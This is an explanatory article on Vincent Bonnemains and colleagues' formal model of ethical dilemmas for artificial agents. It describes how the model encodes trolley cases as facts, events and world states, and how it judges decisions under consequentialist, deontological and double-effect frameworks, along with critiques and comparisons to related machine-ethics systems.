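# Vincent Bonnemains's formal model of ethical dilemmas: decisions, events, facts and consequences

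## How the model describes a dilemma

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make programs account for moral considerations when they compute what to do. Some researchers in the field write ethical theories as formal definitions that a program can apply. Vincent Bonnemains, Claire Saurel and Catherine Tessier did this in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* (2016) for situations in which every available choice violates some moral principle. Their model consists of a notation in which an artificial agent describes such a situation and a set of functions that evaluate each decision open to the agent under three ethical theories.

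The authors worked at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and presented the model in The Hague on 30 August 2016, at the first workshop on *Ethics in the Design of Intelligent Agents*. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018), a journal article, revised and extended the model. ONERA was a partner in ETHICAA, a project on ethics and autonomous agents that the French National Research Agency funded for 55 months from January 2014.

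The larger aim was to build an authority-sharing manager, software that would manage how a robot and its human operator share authority over decisions with ethical stakes. The two may judge the same decision differently, so the manager needs arguments as well as verdicts. In 2018 Bonnemains and colleagues described a machine that suggests possible decisions to the operator, with arguments for and against each, some of them from ethical theories that the operator might not have considered. The arguments took longer to develop than the verdicts, and in a later thesis proposal, *Elaboration de justifications de décisions pour un agent autonome*, ONERA still asked a doctoral student to construct justifications that an operator or a designer could understand.

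Bonnemains and colleagues drew on two earlier models but thought each was incomplete. Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had written a logic program for a trolley dilemma, but it tested whether a harm was proportionate only by counting the lives saved. Nicolas Cointe, Grégory Bonnet and Olivier Boissier had given agents a way to judge one another's actions, but their model did not cover how an action changes the world or how one event causes another. Much of the new notation addresses this second gap.

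In 2016 Bonnemains and colleagues defined an ethical dilemma as a situation in which any decision means "overriding one of our principles". Their main examples are two well-known trolley cases. In the switch case, which they call the "crazy trolley", a trolley that cannot stop is heading for five people working on the track, and the agent can divert it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, which they call the "fatman" trolley, the agent stands on a bridge over the track beside a man heavy enough to stop the trolley, and can save the five by pushing him off.

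### Assumptions

Before defining anything else, the authors fix what the agent knows and whose point of view counts:

- The agent decides and acts in a complex world that changes.
- The agent has to choose among all the possible decisions, and doing nothing is one of them.
- The agent knows all the possible decisions and all the effects of each.
- Good and bad, positive and negative, are so from the agent's point of view. A decision is good if it meets the agent's moral values, and a fact is positive if it is beneficial for the agent.
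- Every human life is equal to every other.

In 2018 Bonnemains and colleagues called the equality of lives a strong assumption, which they made to avoid the further ethical problem of comparing what lives are worth. The phrase "beneficial for the agent" has to be read loosely, as something like "valued by the agent or its designer", because both papers count the survival of five strangers on a railway line as positive even though it does the agent no good in the ordinary sense.

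### Facts, events and effects

The basic unit of the notation is the fact, also called a state component. It is a variable about one item that can take only two opposed values, one the negation of the other. The item can be an object, a living being or a group of either. In the trolley cases, f₅ means that five people are alive. The authors write the opposed value, that the same five people are dead, with a small circle over the symbol, shown in plain type as f₅°. The circle can mean either a loss as opposed to a gain or merely the absence of a gain, and the modeller has to specify which for each fact. The authors use "fact" somewhat loosely for both the variable and its values, listing f₅ and f₅° as separate members of the set of facts. This lets them speak of a "negative fact" when a variable has taken a bad value.

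A world state is a vector that lists the current value of each fact in a fixed order. If each of n facts can take two values, there are 2ⁿ possible states, so the two facts in the switch case allow four.

A decision is the agent's choice to act, or to do nothing and let the world evolve. An event is something that happens in the world and changes it. The effect of an event is the resulting world state, which contains the same facts as the previous state, possibly with different values.

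Three functions connect these notions. D is the set of decisions, E the set of events, S the set of world states, and V the set of three verdicts: acceptable, undetermined and unacceptable.

- Event : D → E takes a decision and returns the event that it triggers.
- Consequence : E × S → S takes an event and the current state and returns the new state.
- Judgement : D × S → V takes a decision and the current state and returns a verdict.

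If the agent takes decision d in the initial state i, the effect is therefore Consequence(Event(d), i).

Each ethical theory has its own Judgement function, which returns "acceptable" if the decision violates none of the theory's principles, "unacceptable" if it violates any, and "undetermined" if one cannot tell. In consequentialist ethics, only the effects of a decision matter, and the best decision is the one with the best effects. In deontological ethics, only the nature of the decision itself matters. The Doctrine of Double Effect permits a harm as the proportionate side effect of a permissible act, but never as an end or as a means.

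The model leaves out virtue ethics, the third of the major theories the authors found in the literature. In 2016 they thought it difficult to confer virtues on an artificial agent, because virtues are complex human properties. In 2018 they gave a better reason, which was that an agent has to respect a virtue over time, so one generous act does not make it generous. Judgement takes one decision and one state, with no record of past conduct, so it lacks the information that a theory about character needs.

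### Why decisions and events are separate

Most of the models that Bonnemains and colleagues reviewed reason about actions. They replaced the action with a decision and an event because other agents and natural processes also change the agent's world. A model that contains only actions cannot easily represent a choice not to intervene, or to let somebody else act. In their notation, "do nothing" is a decision like any other, and an event follows from it.

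Bonnemains and colleagues compare the model to the situation calculus and the event calculus, two logical languages for reasoning about change. Both languages describe the world by fluents, which are properties that can hold at one time and fail at another, and both have rules for how actions or events change them. The model's facts are close to fluents, and Consequence, like the rules, determines how events change them. The two calculi can follow a long series of events, whereas the worked examples apply Consequence only once. Since Consequence outputs a state, it could be applied again to that state and a further event. Bonnemains and colleagues mention this possibility and note that a perfect consequentialist would have to assess every later consequence as well, which they consider impossible.

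The authors acknowledge that Consequence also fails to distinguish an event that brings about a fact from one that prevents something that would otherwise have happened. When the agent diverts the trolley, the five are alive before and after, so their entry in the vector stays the same and does not record the rescue. The authors add a separate symbol for causation, but use it only for the Doctrine of Double Effect.

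### The two trolley cases in the notation

The switch case needs two facts, one for each track. The fact f₁ means that the person alone on one track is alive, and f₁° means that this person is dead.

- Initial state: i = [f₅, f₁]
- Decisions: move the switch; do nothing
- Event(move the switch) = train hits one person
- Consequence(train hits one person, i) = [f₅, f₁°]
- Event(do nothing) = train hits five people
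- Consequence(train hits five people, i) = [f₅°, f₁]

The agent then sorts each effect into positive and negative facts. Moving the switch has the positive fact f₅ and the negative fact f₁°, and doing nothing has the positive fact f₁ and the negative fact f₅°. These facts are the theories' only input about what happens on the tracks.

The authors change very little for the footbridge case. They replace f₁ with a fact about the man on the bridge, which they call *fat*, and the decision to move the switch with the decision to push him. Pushing him leads to the event that the trolley hits him, which has the effect [f₅, fat°]. Doing nothing leads to the same event as in the switch case.

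If f₁ replaces *fat*, the states are exactly those of the switch case. Many people feel a strong moral difference between turning a switch and pushing a man to his death, but the world states don't represent it. The modeller adds it by separately stating that pushing is a bad decision by nature while moving the switch is neutral, and that the man's death brings about the survival of the five.

The definitions also imply that the same decision must always have the same event, because Event takes only a decision as input. Neither paper points this out. The problem doesn't show in the trolley cases, because doing nothing lets the trolley hit five people in both. But the authors also mention in passing an agent that witnesses one person lying to another. If that agent does nothing, the event would have to be that the lie succeeds, but Event(do nothing) is already "train hits five people", and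 a function cannot have both values for the same input. The modeller therefore has to write a new Event function by hand for every dilemma, or invent a new decision each time, such as "do nothing about the trolley".

Giving Event the current state as a second input, as Consequence and Judgement already have, would not be enough to fix this, because the states as currently defined do not include the trolley among their facts. The initial state [f₅, f₁] is true whenever all six people are alive, whether or not a trolley is coming. The agent's knowledge that inaction will kill five people comes entirely from the line the modeller wrote for Event.

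### Certain effects and chosen facts

Event and Consequence each return exactly one value, so every decision has exactly one future. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that some effects in the real world are uncertain or unexpected. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption of certainty. They also describe the world with two-valued variables, but they map each action to a set of branches. A branch is a sequence of events, and each event consists of a variable, its new value and a probability. In their example, an agent can take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. Taking the apple has one branch. Tossing the coin has two, and in one of them the agent wins the holiday, with a probability of 0.5.

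Branches would matter a good deal on the footbridge, where nobody could be sure that a man's body would stop a trolley. Pushing him could lead to one branch in which the five survive and another in which all six die. The notation of Bonnemains and colleagues has a state for the second outcome, [f₅°, fat°], but the encoding gives the agent no way to treat it as a risk of pushing. Branches also add work, because someone has to find them and estimate their probabilities. Kolker and colleagues' program takes the branches as given.

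Choosing the facts is a harder problem, and probability does not solve it. Bonnemains and colleagues accept that no set of facts can be exhaustive and that the modeller has to select those that matter, or seem to matter. Their rule is to keep only facts whose values change because of the agent's decision. This rule admits more facts than they use. Moving the switch changes its position and the life of the dead worker's family, but neither appears in the vector. They must also be selecting facts by some further sense of relevance, which they do not formalise.

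The rule also excludes any information that stays the same whatever the agent decides. The authors say that one might weigh the footbridge case differently with more information about who the man and the five people are, but the rule excludes that information from the start because the decision doesn't change who they are. It also excludes a promise the agent made beforehand, or a warning that the workers ignored.

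Even a well-chosen fact may need more than two values. Bonnemains and his co-authors acknowledge this in the case of a drone that can shield civilians from a missile only by sacrificing itself and its mission. The mission's goal is "not reached" both before and after the sacrifice, although afterwards the drone can no longer reach it. They suggest a third value, "compromised", and expect their functions to work with it, with some change to the circle notation. That seems right for the functions, but a modeller would still have to decide how many values are enough, for instance for a worker who survives being hit by the trolley but has terrible injuries.

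### Recognising a dilemma

The model assumes that the agent already knows it faces a dilemma. Bonnemains and colleagues set aside the question of recognition in a note. ETHICAA's white paper *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), which Bonnemains and Tessier wrote with other members of the project a few months later, explains that recognition matters because a robot that recognises a dilemma can raise an alarm and call in its operator. The white paper also proposes a test, under which a situation is a dilemma if every possible decision is unsatisfactory. A decision is unsatisfactory if at least one resulting fact is negative or if the decision is bad in itself, as lying may be even when all its results are good.

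The switch case passes this test, because moving the switch leads to f₁° and doing nothing leads to f₅°. But if the agent's sensors miss the lone worker, f₁ drops out of the vector. Moving the switch then has no negative fact, so the choice looks easy to the agent even though it is a dilemma. ETHICAA warns that an agent that fails to detect a negative consequence may fail to identify the dilemma.

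The test also counts some choices as dilemmas that don't meet the 2016 definition, which requires the options to override a moral principle. For example, a commuter may have to choose between paying for a bus, paying for a taxi, and staying at home and losing a day's wages. Every option involves a negative fact, so the choice passes the test, but none of them overrides a moral principle.

It would help to grade the harm, as Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025) do in *ApplE*, an ontology of ethical decisions (a formal vocabulary of classes and relations that a program can query). A consequence in ApplE can have a severity, a utility and a duration. Each agent can have a role and a moral intention, and the ontology separates the active agent, who does something, from the passive agents whom the action affects. In the footbridge dilemma, ApplE could record whether the person deciding is a railway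 employee or a passer-by. Aijaz and colleagues admit that the descriptions of consequences may be difficult to assign, and they find it easier to compare the available courses of action. ApplE links an action to its consequences by a stated relation, whereas Bonnemains and colleagues use a function from one world state to the next.

The sparser notation is probably enough for the trolley cases. Its sparseness is most limiting when intention matters, because Bonnemains and colleagues simply assume that the agent never wishes a negative fact to happen. A doctor who gives a fatal dose of morphine to relieve pain and one who gives the same dose to kill would have the same initial state, event and effect.

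## Judging a decision by its consequences or by its nature

To compare effects under the consequentialist framework, the agent needs the world states, a way to identify the good and bad facts in each effect, and a way to rank one group of facts against another.

### Comparing effects

Two functions sort the facts:

- Positive : S → P(F) takes a world state and returns the facts in it that the agent counts as good.
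- Negative : S → P(F) takes a world state and returns the facts in it that the agent counts as bad.

P(F) is the set of all subsets of F, the set of facts. A fact cannot be both good and bad in the same state, but it can be neither, because the definitions do not require the two functions to cover every fact. The functions contain no theory of what makes a fact good or bad. In 2018 Bonnemains and colleagues asked whether good comes from moral rules, from the law or from people's happiness, and thought that hardly anyone could answer. They instead let the modeller list the good and bad facts, and added that the lists may change with the circumstances, for instance in a military setting.

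The preference relation, ≻, ranks sets of facts. F₁ ≻ F₂ means that the agent prefers F₁ to F₂. The relation has three properties:

- Irreflexive: the agent never prefers a set to itself.
- Asymmetric: if the agent prefers F₁ to F₂, it does not prefer F₂ to F₁.
- Transitive: if the agent prefers F₁ to F₂ and F₂ to F₃, it prefers F₁ to F₃.

A relation with these properties is a strict order, which can leave some pairs unranked. The authors accept that the agent will sometimes be unable to compare two effects. In 2016 they applied the relation directly to sets. In 2018 they defined it on single facts and extended it to sets with another rule, which does not always preserve the three properties.

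Suppose that decision d₁ triggers event e₁, decision d₂ triggers event e₂, and the initial state is i. Then d₁ is better than d₂ if it meets two conditions:

- Better good: Positive(Consequence(e₁, i)) ≻ Positive(Consequence(e₂, i))
- Lesser evil: Negative(Consequence(e₁, i)) ≻ Negative(Consequence(e₂, i))

Between sets of bad facts, ≻ amounts to "less bad than". If d₁ meets both conditions against d₂, it is acceptable and d₂ is unacceptable. If neither decision meets both conditions against the other, both are undetermined.

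When there are more than two possible decisions, a decision is acceptable only if it beats every other one. A decision that loses to any other is unacceptable because it cannot be the best, even if no decision beats all the rest.

### Consequentialist verdicts on the trolley cases

In the switch case, the agent ranks the facts by counting lives. It prefers five people alive to one, so {f₅} ≻ {f₁}, and one person dead to five, so {f₁°} ≻ {f₅°}. Moving the switch leads to f₅ and f₁°. This decision meets both conditions, so it is acceptable, and doing nothing is unacceptable.

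In the footbridge case, *fat* replaces f₁ and the rest of the calculation stays the same, so pushing the man is acceptable and doing nothing is unacceptable. The framework cannot distinguish the cases, because swapping one person for another changes neither the number of survivors nor the number of dead.

This isn't an error in the formalisation, since a strict consequentialist would also say that only the survivors and the dead matter. Bonnemains and colleagues treat it as a reason not to rely on one theory alone. A modeller could separate the cases by adding a fact, and one of their 2018 examples adds that the agent becomes a murderer by pushing. But the modeller would then be answering the moral question the two cases raise, by deciding that pushing makes the agent a murderer and moving the switch does not.

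The framework also handles ties badly. Suppose the agent can divert the trolley to the left or to the right, with one worker on each side track and five people straight ahead. Doing nothing is worse than either diversion, so it is unacceptable. Each diversion kills one worker, and since all lives are equal, neither is better than the other. No decision is better than all the others, so none is acceptable under the framework, although most consequentialists would accept either diversion. A strict order cannot record that two sets are equally good. It leaves them unranked, as it does when the agent has no basis for comparing them.

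### When the two conditions disagree

The better-good and lesser-evil conditions come from positive and negative consequentialism, which aim at the most good and the least harm, respectively. In the trolley cases, both conditions express the same comparison, so requiring both is no stricter than requiring one. Bonnemains and his coauthors do not mention this, but it follows from their definitions.

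Take two decisions, and suppose that each fact has one good value and one bad value. The authors' rule for selecting facts excludes any fact that has the same value whatever the agent decides. Every good fact under one decision must therefore reappear under the other as the matching bad fact. Let A be the set of good facts under d₁ and B the set of good facts under d₂, and write A° and B° for the sets of their opposed values. The bad facts under d₁ are then B°, and the bad facts under d₂ are A°. For d₁ to be better, the conditions are:

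- Better good: A ≻ B
- Lesser evil: B° ≻ A°

If the agent prefers A to B exactly when it would rather lose B than lose A, the two conditions always agree. In the switch case, A is {f₅} and B is {f₁}, and anyone who would rather have five people alive than one would also rather have one dead than five.

The conditions can disagree only if the agent does not rank losses in this way. For example, a town council may have to choose between a fireworks display and treatment for one patient in severe pain. The agent might rank the display as a greater good than the patient's relief, because thousands of people would enjoy it, but rank the patient's pain as a much worse evil than the lack of a display. The display then meets only the better-good condition and the treatment meets only the lesser-evil condition, so both are undetermined. Positive and negative consequentialists give different advice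 in such cases, and the framework does not provide a way to choose between them.

### The utilitarian version and fields

In 2018 Bonnemains and colleagues renamed the consequentialist framework "utilitarian", because consequentialism is a family of theories that includes egoism, and they reasoned that designers mostly want machines to be helpful rather than selfish. The two conditions and the verdicts stayed the same.

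The new name fits only loosely. A classical utilitarian adds up everyone's gains and subtracts everyone's losses, so a large enough benefit can outweigh a harm. The framework never weighs good facts against bad ones, so it gives no answer about the fireworks. It also includes only the agent and the people and goods that the dilemma concerns, because the authors consider it impossible to compute the consequences for all people and goods.

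A more substantial addition was the field, a category of facts such as human lives or goods. The function Field assigns each fact to a field, and a second preference relation ranks the fields. This was meant to allow comparisons between facts that have no common measure, such as a number of people and the financial value of strategic goods. In its white paper, ETHICAA accepts numbers for consequences that are numerical by nature, such as a count of victims or a financial gain, but warns that reducing other facts to numbers can lead to dangerous comparisons.

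If the modeller ranks human lives above goods, two rules follow:

- The agent prefers any good fact about human lives to any good fact about goods.
- The agent prefers any bad fact about goods to any bad fact about human lives.

Bonnemains and his co-authors compare this to a lexicographic preference, which works like alphabetical order, where the first letter decides the order unless two words share it. Fields make no difference in the trolley cases, because every fact there concerns human lives. When two facts belong to different fields, the rules rank losses in the reverse order of gains, so the better-good and lesser-evil conditions cannot conflict over them.

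Bonnemains and his co-authors object that their own method ranks facts "whatever the magnitude". If the human field included minor injuries, an agent would have to let a power station burn down to spare someone a sprained ankle. A modeller could define narrower fields, with deaths at the top and sprains below power stations, but would then be accounting for magnitude by hand.

The modeller cannot simply add an exception either. The authors describe fields as a fallback for facts that the agent cannot otherwise compare, but their formulas apply to every pair of facts in different fields. If the modeller also stated that saving the power station is better than preventing the sprain, the agent would prefer each fact to the other, so the relation would no longer be asymmetric.

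### Deontological ethics

In the deontological framework, the function DecisionNature : D → N assigns each decision a label for its nature from the set N. In 2016, N had four labels: good, neutral, bad and undetermined. The authors ordered three of them, bad < neutral < good, and left out "undetermined" because it represents a lack of information.

The verdict depends only on the label, whatever the initial state:

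- A good or neutral decision is acceptable.
- A bad decision is unacceptable.
- A decision of undetermined nature is undetermined.

The 2018 article drops the "undetermined" label and the rule that went with it. The framework can therefore no longer return an undetermined verdict, although the set of possible verdicts still includes one. The change is hard to reconcile with the article's remark that judging the nature of some decisions can be "tricky or even impossible", because a modeller who cannot judge a decision must now call it good, neutral or bad instead of using the label available in 2016.

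Labelling a decision good rather than neutral has no effect on the verdict. If the modeller labelled rescuing someone good and walking past neutral, an agent would find both decisions acceptable. To express a duty to rescue, the modeller would have to label walking past as bad.

In the trolley cases the authors assign these labels:

- Move the switch: neutral, so acceptable
- Push the man: bad, so unacceptable
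- Do nothing: neutral in both cases, so acceptable

Unlike the consequentialist framework, the deontological framework distinguishes the two trolley cases, but only because the authors labelled the two decisions differently. They supplied the judgment that pushing is bad as an input to the calculation, and the verdict restates it.

### Where the labels come from

The authors know that the labels need a justification. In 2016 they gave "to kill" as an example of a bad decision, and in 2018 they asked why it should be bad but gave no answer. They say that the framework is close to following norms or to Kant's theory. But a code of norms contains rules that apply to new cases, and Kant proposed a test for the principles on which people act. DecisionNature has no such rules or test, so a modeller can't use it to judge a decision that nobody has labelled yet.

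The wording of a decision can also change its label. Moving the switch kills someone, so one could describe it as "to kill" and label it bad. The authors avoid this by describing only the physical act and leaving the death to the event and its effect. But pushing a man is also just a physical act, and would be good if it got him out of the trolley's way. It seems bad on the footbridge because of what happens to him next, which the framework is supposed to ignore.

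Other researchers have automated more of this work. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020), a survey of the field, describes ETHAN, a system for cases in which the rules of civil air navigation conflict. ETHAN relates the rules to four ranked principles: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, and do not damage property. It then looks for the course of action that violates these principles least. People still choose and rank the principles, but they don't have to label each course of action.

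Tolmeijer et al. class the 2018 model as "configurable ethics", meaning a general framework that users can adapt to their own preferences. On that reading, it is reasonable for users to supply the labels. About three in four of the systems in the survey also require inputs prepared by hand, but most inputs only describe the situation, whereas a label such as "bad" already contains the moral judgement. The survey has a category for informal evaluation on example scenarios, but it lists the model as having no evaluation. That seems fair for the deontological framework, since the trolley cases could only have produced the verdict the authors entered.

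Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia made a similar, general criticism in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017). They argued that much research in computational ethics builds moral information into the program and so gives agents "atomic answers", and they wanted to shift the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. DecisionNature's labels fit this description well, though the criticism was not about DecisionNature in particular.

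### Labels and context

Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that the right label can depend on context. They say, for example, that people would probably judge reporting a criminal differently from reporting someone in 1945. But their function DecisionNature takes only the decision as input, so if the decision in both cases is "report someone", it must return the same label. This follows from the definition, although Bonnemains and colleagues do not draw the conclusion themselves.

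A modeller could write two decisions, "report a criminal" and "report someone in 1945", and label them separately. This works, but it means the modeller judges the context before the program runs. Adding the world state as an input would not be enough, as it was not for Event, because the facts in the state do not include the year.

The label for doing nothing is an even clearer problem. The model labels it neutral in the trolley cases, so the same function must label it neutral everywhere. ETHICAA's white paper says that choosing not to save a drowning child unquestionably carries moral weight. Yet if the available decisions are "rescue the child" and "do nothing", letting the child drown is acceptable under the deontological framework.

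The white paper also mentions the deontological principle that one must not use other people for one's own ends, which could justify the footbridge label. Pushing the man arguably uses him to stop the trolley, while the worker on the side track plays no part in saving the five. To apply the principle, a program would need information about whether the plan depends on the person who dies, which DecisionNature does not receive.

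## Judging a decision by the Doctrine of Double Effect

The Doctrine of Double Effect concerns acts that have both a good and a bad effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. A common modern example compares two bomber pilots who will kill the same number of civilians. The first aims at a military target and foresees the deaths, while the second aims at the civilians to break the enemy's will. The doctrine can permit the first raid, where the deaths are a side effect, but not the second, where they are a means.

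Catholic writers traditionally set four conditions. The act must be good or indifferent in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately grave reason for allowing it. Bonnemains and colleagues turn three of these into rules and replace the condition about intention with their assumption that the agent never wishes a bad fact to happen.

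### The three rules

Let s be the effect of decision d in the initial state i, so that s = Consequence(Event(d), i). The decision is acceptable if it meets all three rules and unacceptable if it breaks any of them:

- Deontological rule: the decision is good or neutral by nature. DecisionNature(d) ≥ neutral.
- Means rule, which the authors call the "collateral damage rule": no bad fact is a means to a good fact. For every fₙ in Negative(s), there is no fₚ in Positive(s) such that fₙ ⊢ Ffₚ.
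- Proportionality rule: the set of bad facts is proportional to the set of good facts. Negative(s) ≾ Positive(s).

Stating the means rule requires a way to express that one fact leads to another. In the model, p ⊢ Fq means that p brings about q in all possible futures, so p is a way to obtain q. The F, for "finally", comes from linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, in which Fq means that q will be true at some point. The paper's example is buy candy ⊢ F possess candy.

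For proportionality, a ≲ b means that the importance of fact a is lower than, or close to, the importance of fact b. Importance depends on the agent and the context. The authors' simplest illustration is that setting traps is a proportionate response to cockroaches in a house, and dropping an atomic bomb on the house is not. The relation has these properties:

- Reflexive: every fact is proportional to itself. The closest response to a slap is another slap.
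- Transitive: if a ≲ b and b ≲ c, then a ≲ c. If a lie matters less than a theft and a theft less than a murder, a lie matters less than a murder.
- Neither symmetric nor asymmetric: a ≲ b neither implies b ≲ a nor rules it out. It is proportionate to hit someone who threatens you with a gun, but not to threaten someone with a gun because they hit you. Both directions hold only if the two facts are close in importance.

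The symbol ≾ extends the relation ≲ to sets of facts. In the trolley cases each set contains one fact, so ≾ gives the same result as ≲.

Transitivity is hard to combine with "close to", though the authors do not discuss this. Suppose that importance runs from 0 to 100 and that two facts are close if they differ by 5 or less. A harm of 100 is then proportional to a fact of 95, which is proportional to a fact of 90. If the model contains enough facts in between, twenty such steps make the worst possible harm proportional, by transitivity, to a good of no importance. A modeller could avoid this by sorting facts into fixed ranks and treating them as close only if they share a rank.

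### Verdicts on the trolley cases

Bonnemains and his co-authors assume that one death is proportional to the survival of five people, but that five deaths are not proportional to the survival of one. In symbols, f₁° ≲ f₅ holds and f₅° ≲ f₁ does not, and the same is true with *fat* in place of f₁. They also state that the man's death on the footbridge is a means to saving the five (fat° ⊢ Ff₅). None of the other three decisions involves a bad fact that is a means to a good one.

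| Decision | Good or neutral? | Free of harmful means? | Proportional? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch case: move the switch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Switch case: do nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Unacceptable |
| Footbridge case: push the man | No | No | Yes | Unacceptable |
| Footbridge case: do nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Unacceptable |

The verdicts of all three frameworks on the switch case are:

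| Decision | Consequentialist | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the switch | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

And on the footbridge case:

| Decision | Consequentialist | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

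Pushing the man in the footbridge case already breaks the deontological rule, so deleting the means rule would not change any of the four verdicts. Bonnemains and colleagues nevertheless think the case shows how useful the means rule is.

In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) treat the push differently. They accept that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong, but they do not consider pushing bad in itself, as lying or stealing is. The push fails the doctrine's test because it uses a death as a means. This seems closer to the doctrine's purpose, since it is meant to explain why pushing is wrong rather than assume it.

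To compare the frameworks, Bonnemains and colleagues count the decisions on which two frameworks give the same verdict and divide by the total number of decisions. The tables above give these results:

- Consequentialist and double effect: 3 of 4. They disagree only about pushing.
- Deontological and double effect: 2 of 4. They agree about moving the switch and pushing.
- Consequentialist and deontological: 1 of 4. They agree only about moving the switch.

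The paper's own chart also includes a third dilemma, about a drone and a missile launcher, so its values may differ from these. The paper concludes from the chart that the consequentialist and deontological frameworks are quite different, and that double effect is close to both because it has a deontological rule and a proportionality rule.

With so few decisions, the measure depends heavily on individual labels. If the modeller followed Berreby and colleagues and labelled pushing neutral, the deontological framework would accept all four decisions. It would then agree with the consequentialist framework on two decisions and with double effect on only one, reversing which of the two it agrees with more often.

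### Doing nothing

Neither decision open to an agent on the footbridge is acceptable under the double-effect framework. In the switch case, only diverting the trolley is acceptable. Bonnemains and colleagues published the footbridge result in 2018 without commenting on it.

Philosophers usually read the doctrine differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which Bonnemains and colleagues cite, describes it as a "special permission" to cause death as a side effect, combined with a general prohibition on causing death as a means. On this reading, a person may move the switch but does not have to. On the footbridge, the prohibition rules out pushing, so doing nothing is the obvious choice. The model instead makes moving the switch a requirement and rejects doing nothing on the footbridge, even though no other option remains. Bonnemains and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but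 it follows from comparing their verdicts with the usual reading.

The proportionality rule makes standing still unacceptable because it covers every bad fact in the resulting state, including harms that the agent merely allows, such as the deaths of the five. A duty to rescue others when possible could justify this result, but that duty is a separate moral principle, and the agent on the footbridge would still have no acceptable option under the double-effect framework.

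Restricting the rules to harms that the agent causes would solve the problem, but the function Consequence does not distinguish causing a death from failing to prevent it. Berreby and colleagues avoid the problem because their program treats pushing and switching as actions and the trolley's continued movement as an automatic event. The program therefore has no "do nothing" action to judge by the doctrine.

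The framework also does not account for less harmful alternatives. In one traditional formulation, an agent who can achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. Suppose the switch could also send the trolley onto an empty track. Diverting it onto the lone worker would still meet all three rules and be judged "acceptable", because the rules evaluate each decision by itself.

### Deciding what counts as a means

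The modeller has to add the formula fat° ⊢ Ff₅ by hand, because neither Event nor Consequence implies it.

The agent also can't work out from the order of events whether a death is the means of saving the five. If the agent moves the switch or pushes the man, one person dies and the five survive. As a statement about time alone, "if this person dies, the five will be alive" is true in both cases. The only difference is that the pushed man's death is supposed to bring about the five's survival, and the model has no test for that.

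Berreby and colleagues let their program work out the causal connections. They put the train at section 0 of the main track, five people at section 4, another person on a side track and an onlooker on a bridge. They also give the program general rules for how the train moves from section to section and stops when it crashes. When the agent pushes the onlooker onto section 2, the program derives that the train crashes into the onlooker, that this crash prevents the crash with the five, and that the push is impermissible. Someone still has to describe the tracks and write the rules of motion, but doesn't have to state that the harm is a means.

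Bonnemains and colleagues criticised an earlier program by Pereira and Saptawijaya because its programmers stated directly whether each killing was intentional. A similar criticism applies to their own ⊢ relation, because the causal connection must also be stated directly.

Bonnemains and colleagues fairly criticize the 2015 program for only counting lives. Their relation ≲ is more flexible, since it can also relate a loss of money to a feeling of guilt. But they give no method for deciding when ≲ holds, and their assumptions about the trolley cases give the same results as counting lives.

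By 2017 Berreby and her co-authors had a broader measure. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, they multiply the number of people affected by one weight for the group they belong to and another for the right or value at stake. They then subtract the bad effects from the good ones. They test it on a doctor who can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments:

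- Alpha cures 15 patients and kills 20.
- Beta cures 30 and kills 25.
- Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of those cured survive only because they receive organs from the patients who died.

When the doctor values cures and deaths equally, double effect permits only Beta. Alpha does more harm than good. Gamma has the best balance, but it uses some patients' deaths to cure others. This case demonstrates a means rule better than the footbridge case does, because here the rule changes the verdict.

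### The closeness objection

The man's body stops the trolley, so the five would be just as safe if he survived the collision. Someone who pushed him could therefore say that his death was only a side effect of using his body as an obstacle. Almost any harm could escape the doctrine in this way if one described the means narrowly enough.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the harm is so close to the means that it seems wrong to separate them. In *Niebezpieczne związki*, Chyrowicz (2023) traces it to Philippa Foot's article on abortion and double effect, which also introduced the trolley problem.

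The objection applies to fat° ⊢ Ff₅. If the man died of a heart attack on the bridge, the trolley would still kill the five, so his death does not bring about their survival in every possible future. Taken literally, then, the formula is false, and pushing him would satisfy the means rule. The authors explain that the five survive because the man "is pushed". That is more plausible, but the push is a decision, and the means rule only covers facts in the resulting state.

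The verdict would stay the same because the push would still break the deontological rule, but the explanation would change. This matters because Bonnemains and his co-authors want their agent to explain its judgements to a human operator, and an agent that said the man's death saves the five would give the operator a false reason.

A modeller could add the fact that the trolley hits the man, count it as bad whether or not he dies, and state that it brings about the survival of the five. This works for the footbridge, but it gives no general way to decide which harms are close enough to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have not found a clear solution either.

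Warren Quinn proposes asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something because that involvement serves the agent's purpose, whether or not the harm itself is useful. Pushing the man fits this description because the plan needs him on the track. Moving the switch does not, because the plan would still work if the side track were empty. The model could not express Quinn's distinction with ⊢ alone, because ⊢ relates one fact to another and does not represent an agent's purposes.

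Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a test that gives a similar result. They treat one effect as a means to a later one if removing the people and objects involved in the earlier effect would prevent the later one. If they remove the worker from the side track, the people on the main track still survive, but if they remove the man from the footbridge case, those people die. The test doesn't need to separate the man's death from the position of his body, because removing him removes both.

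The test can also wrongly count a side effect as a means, and Bonnemains and his coauthors admit that it is "far from perfect". Suppose a lifeguard cuts their foot while running to save a swimmer. Without the lifeguard there would be no rescue, so the test counts the cut as a means to the rescue. The rescue would then violate the doctrine.
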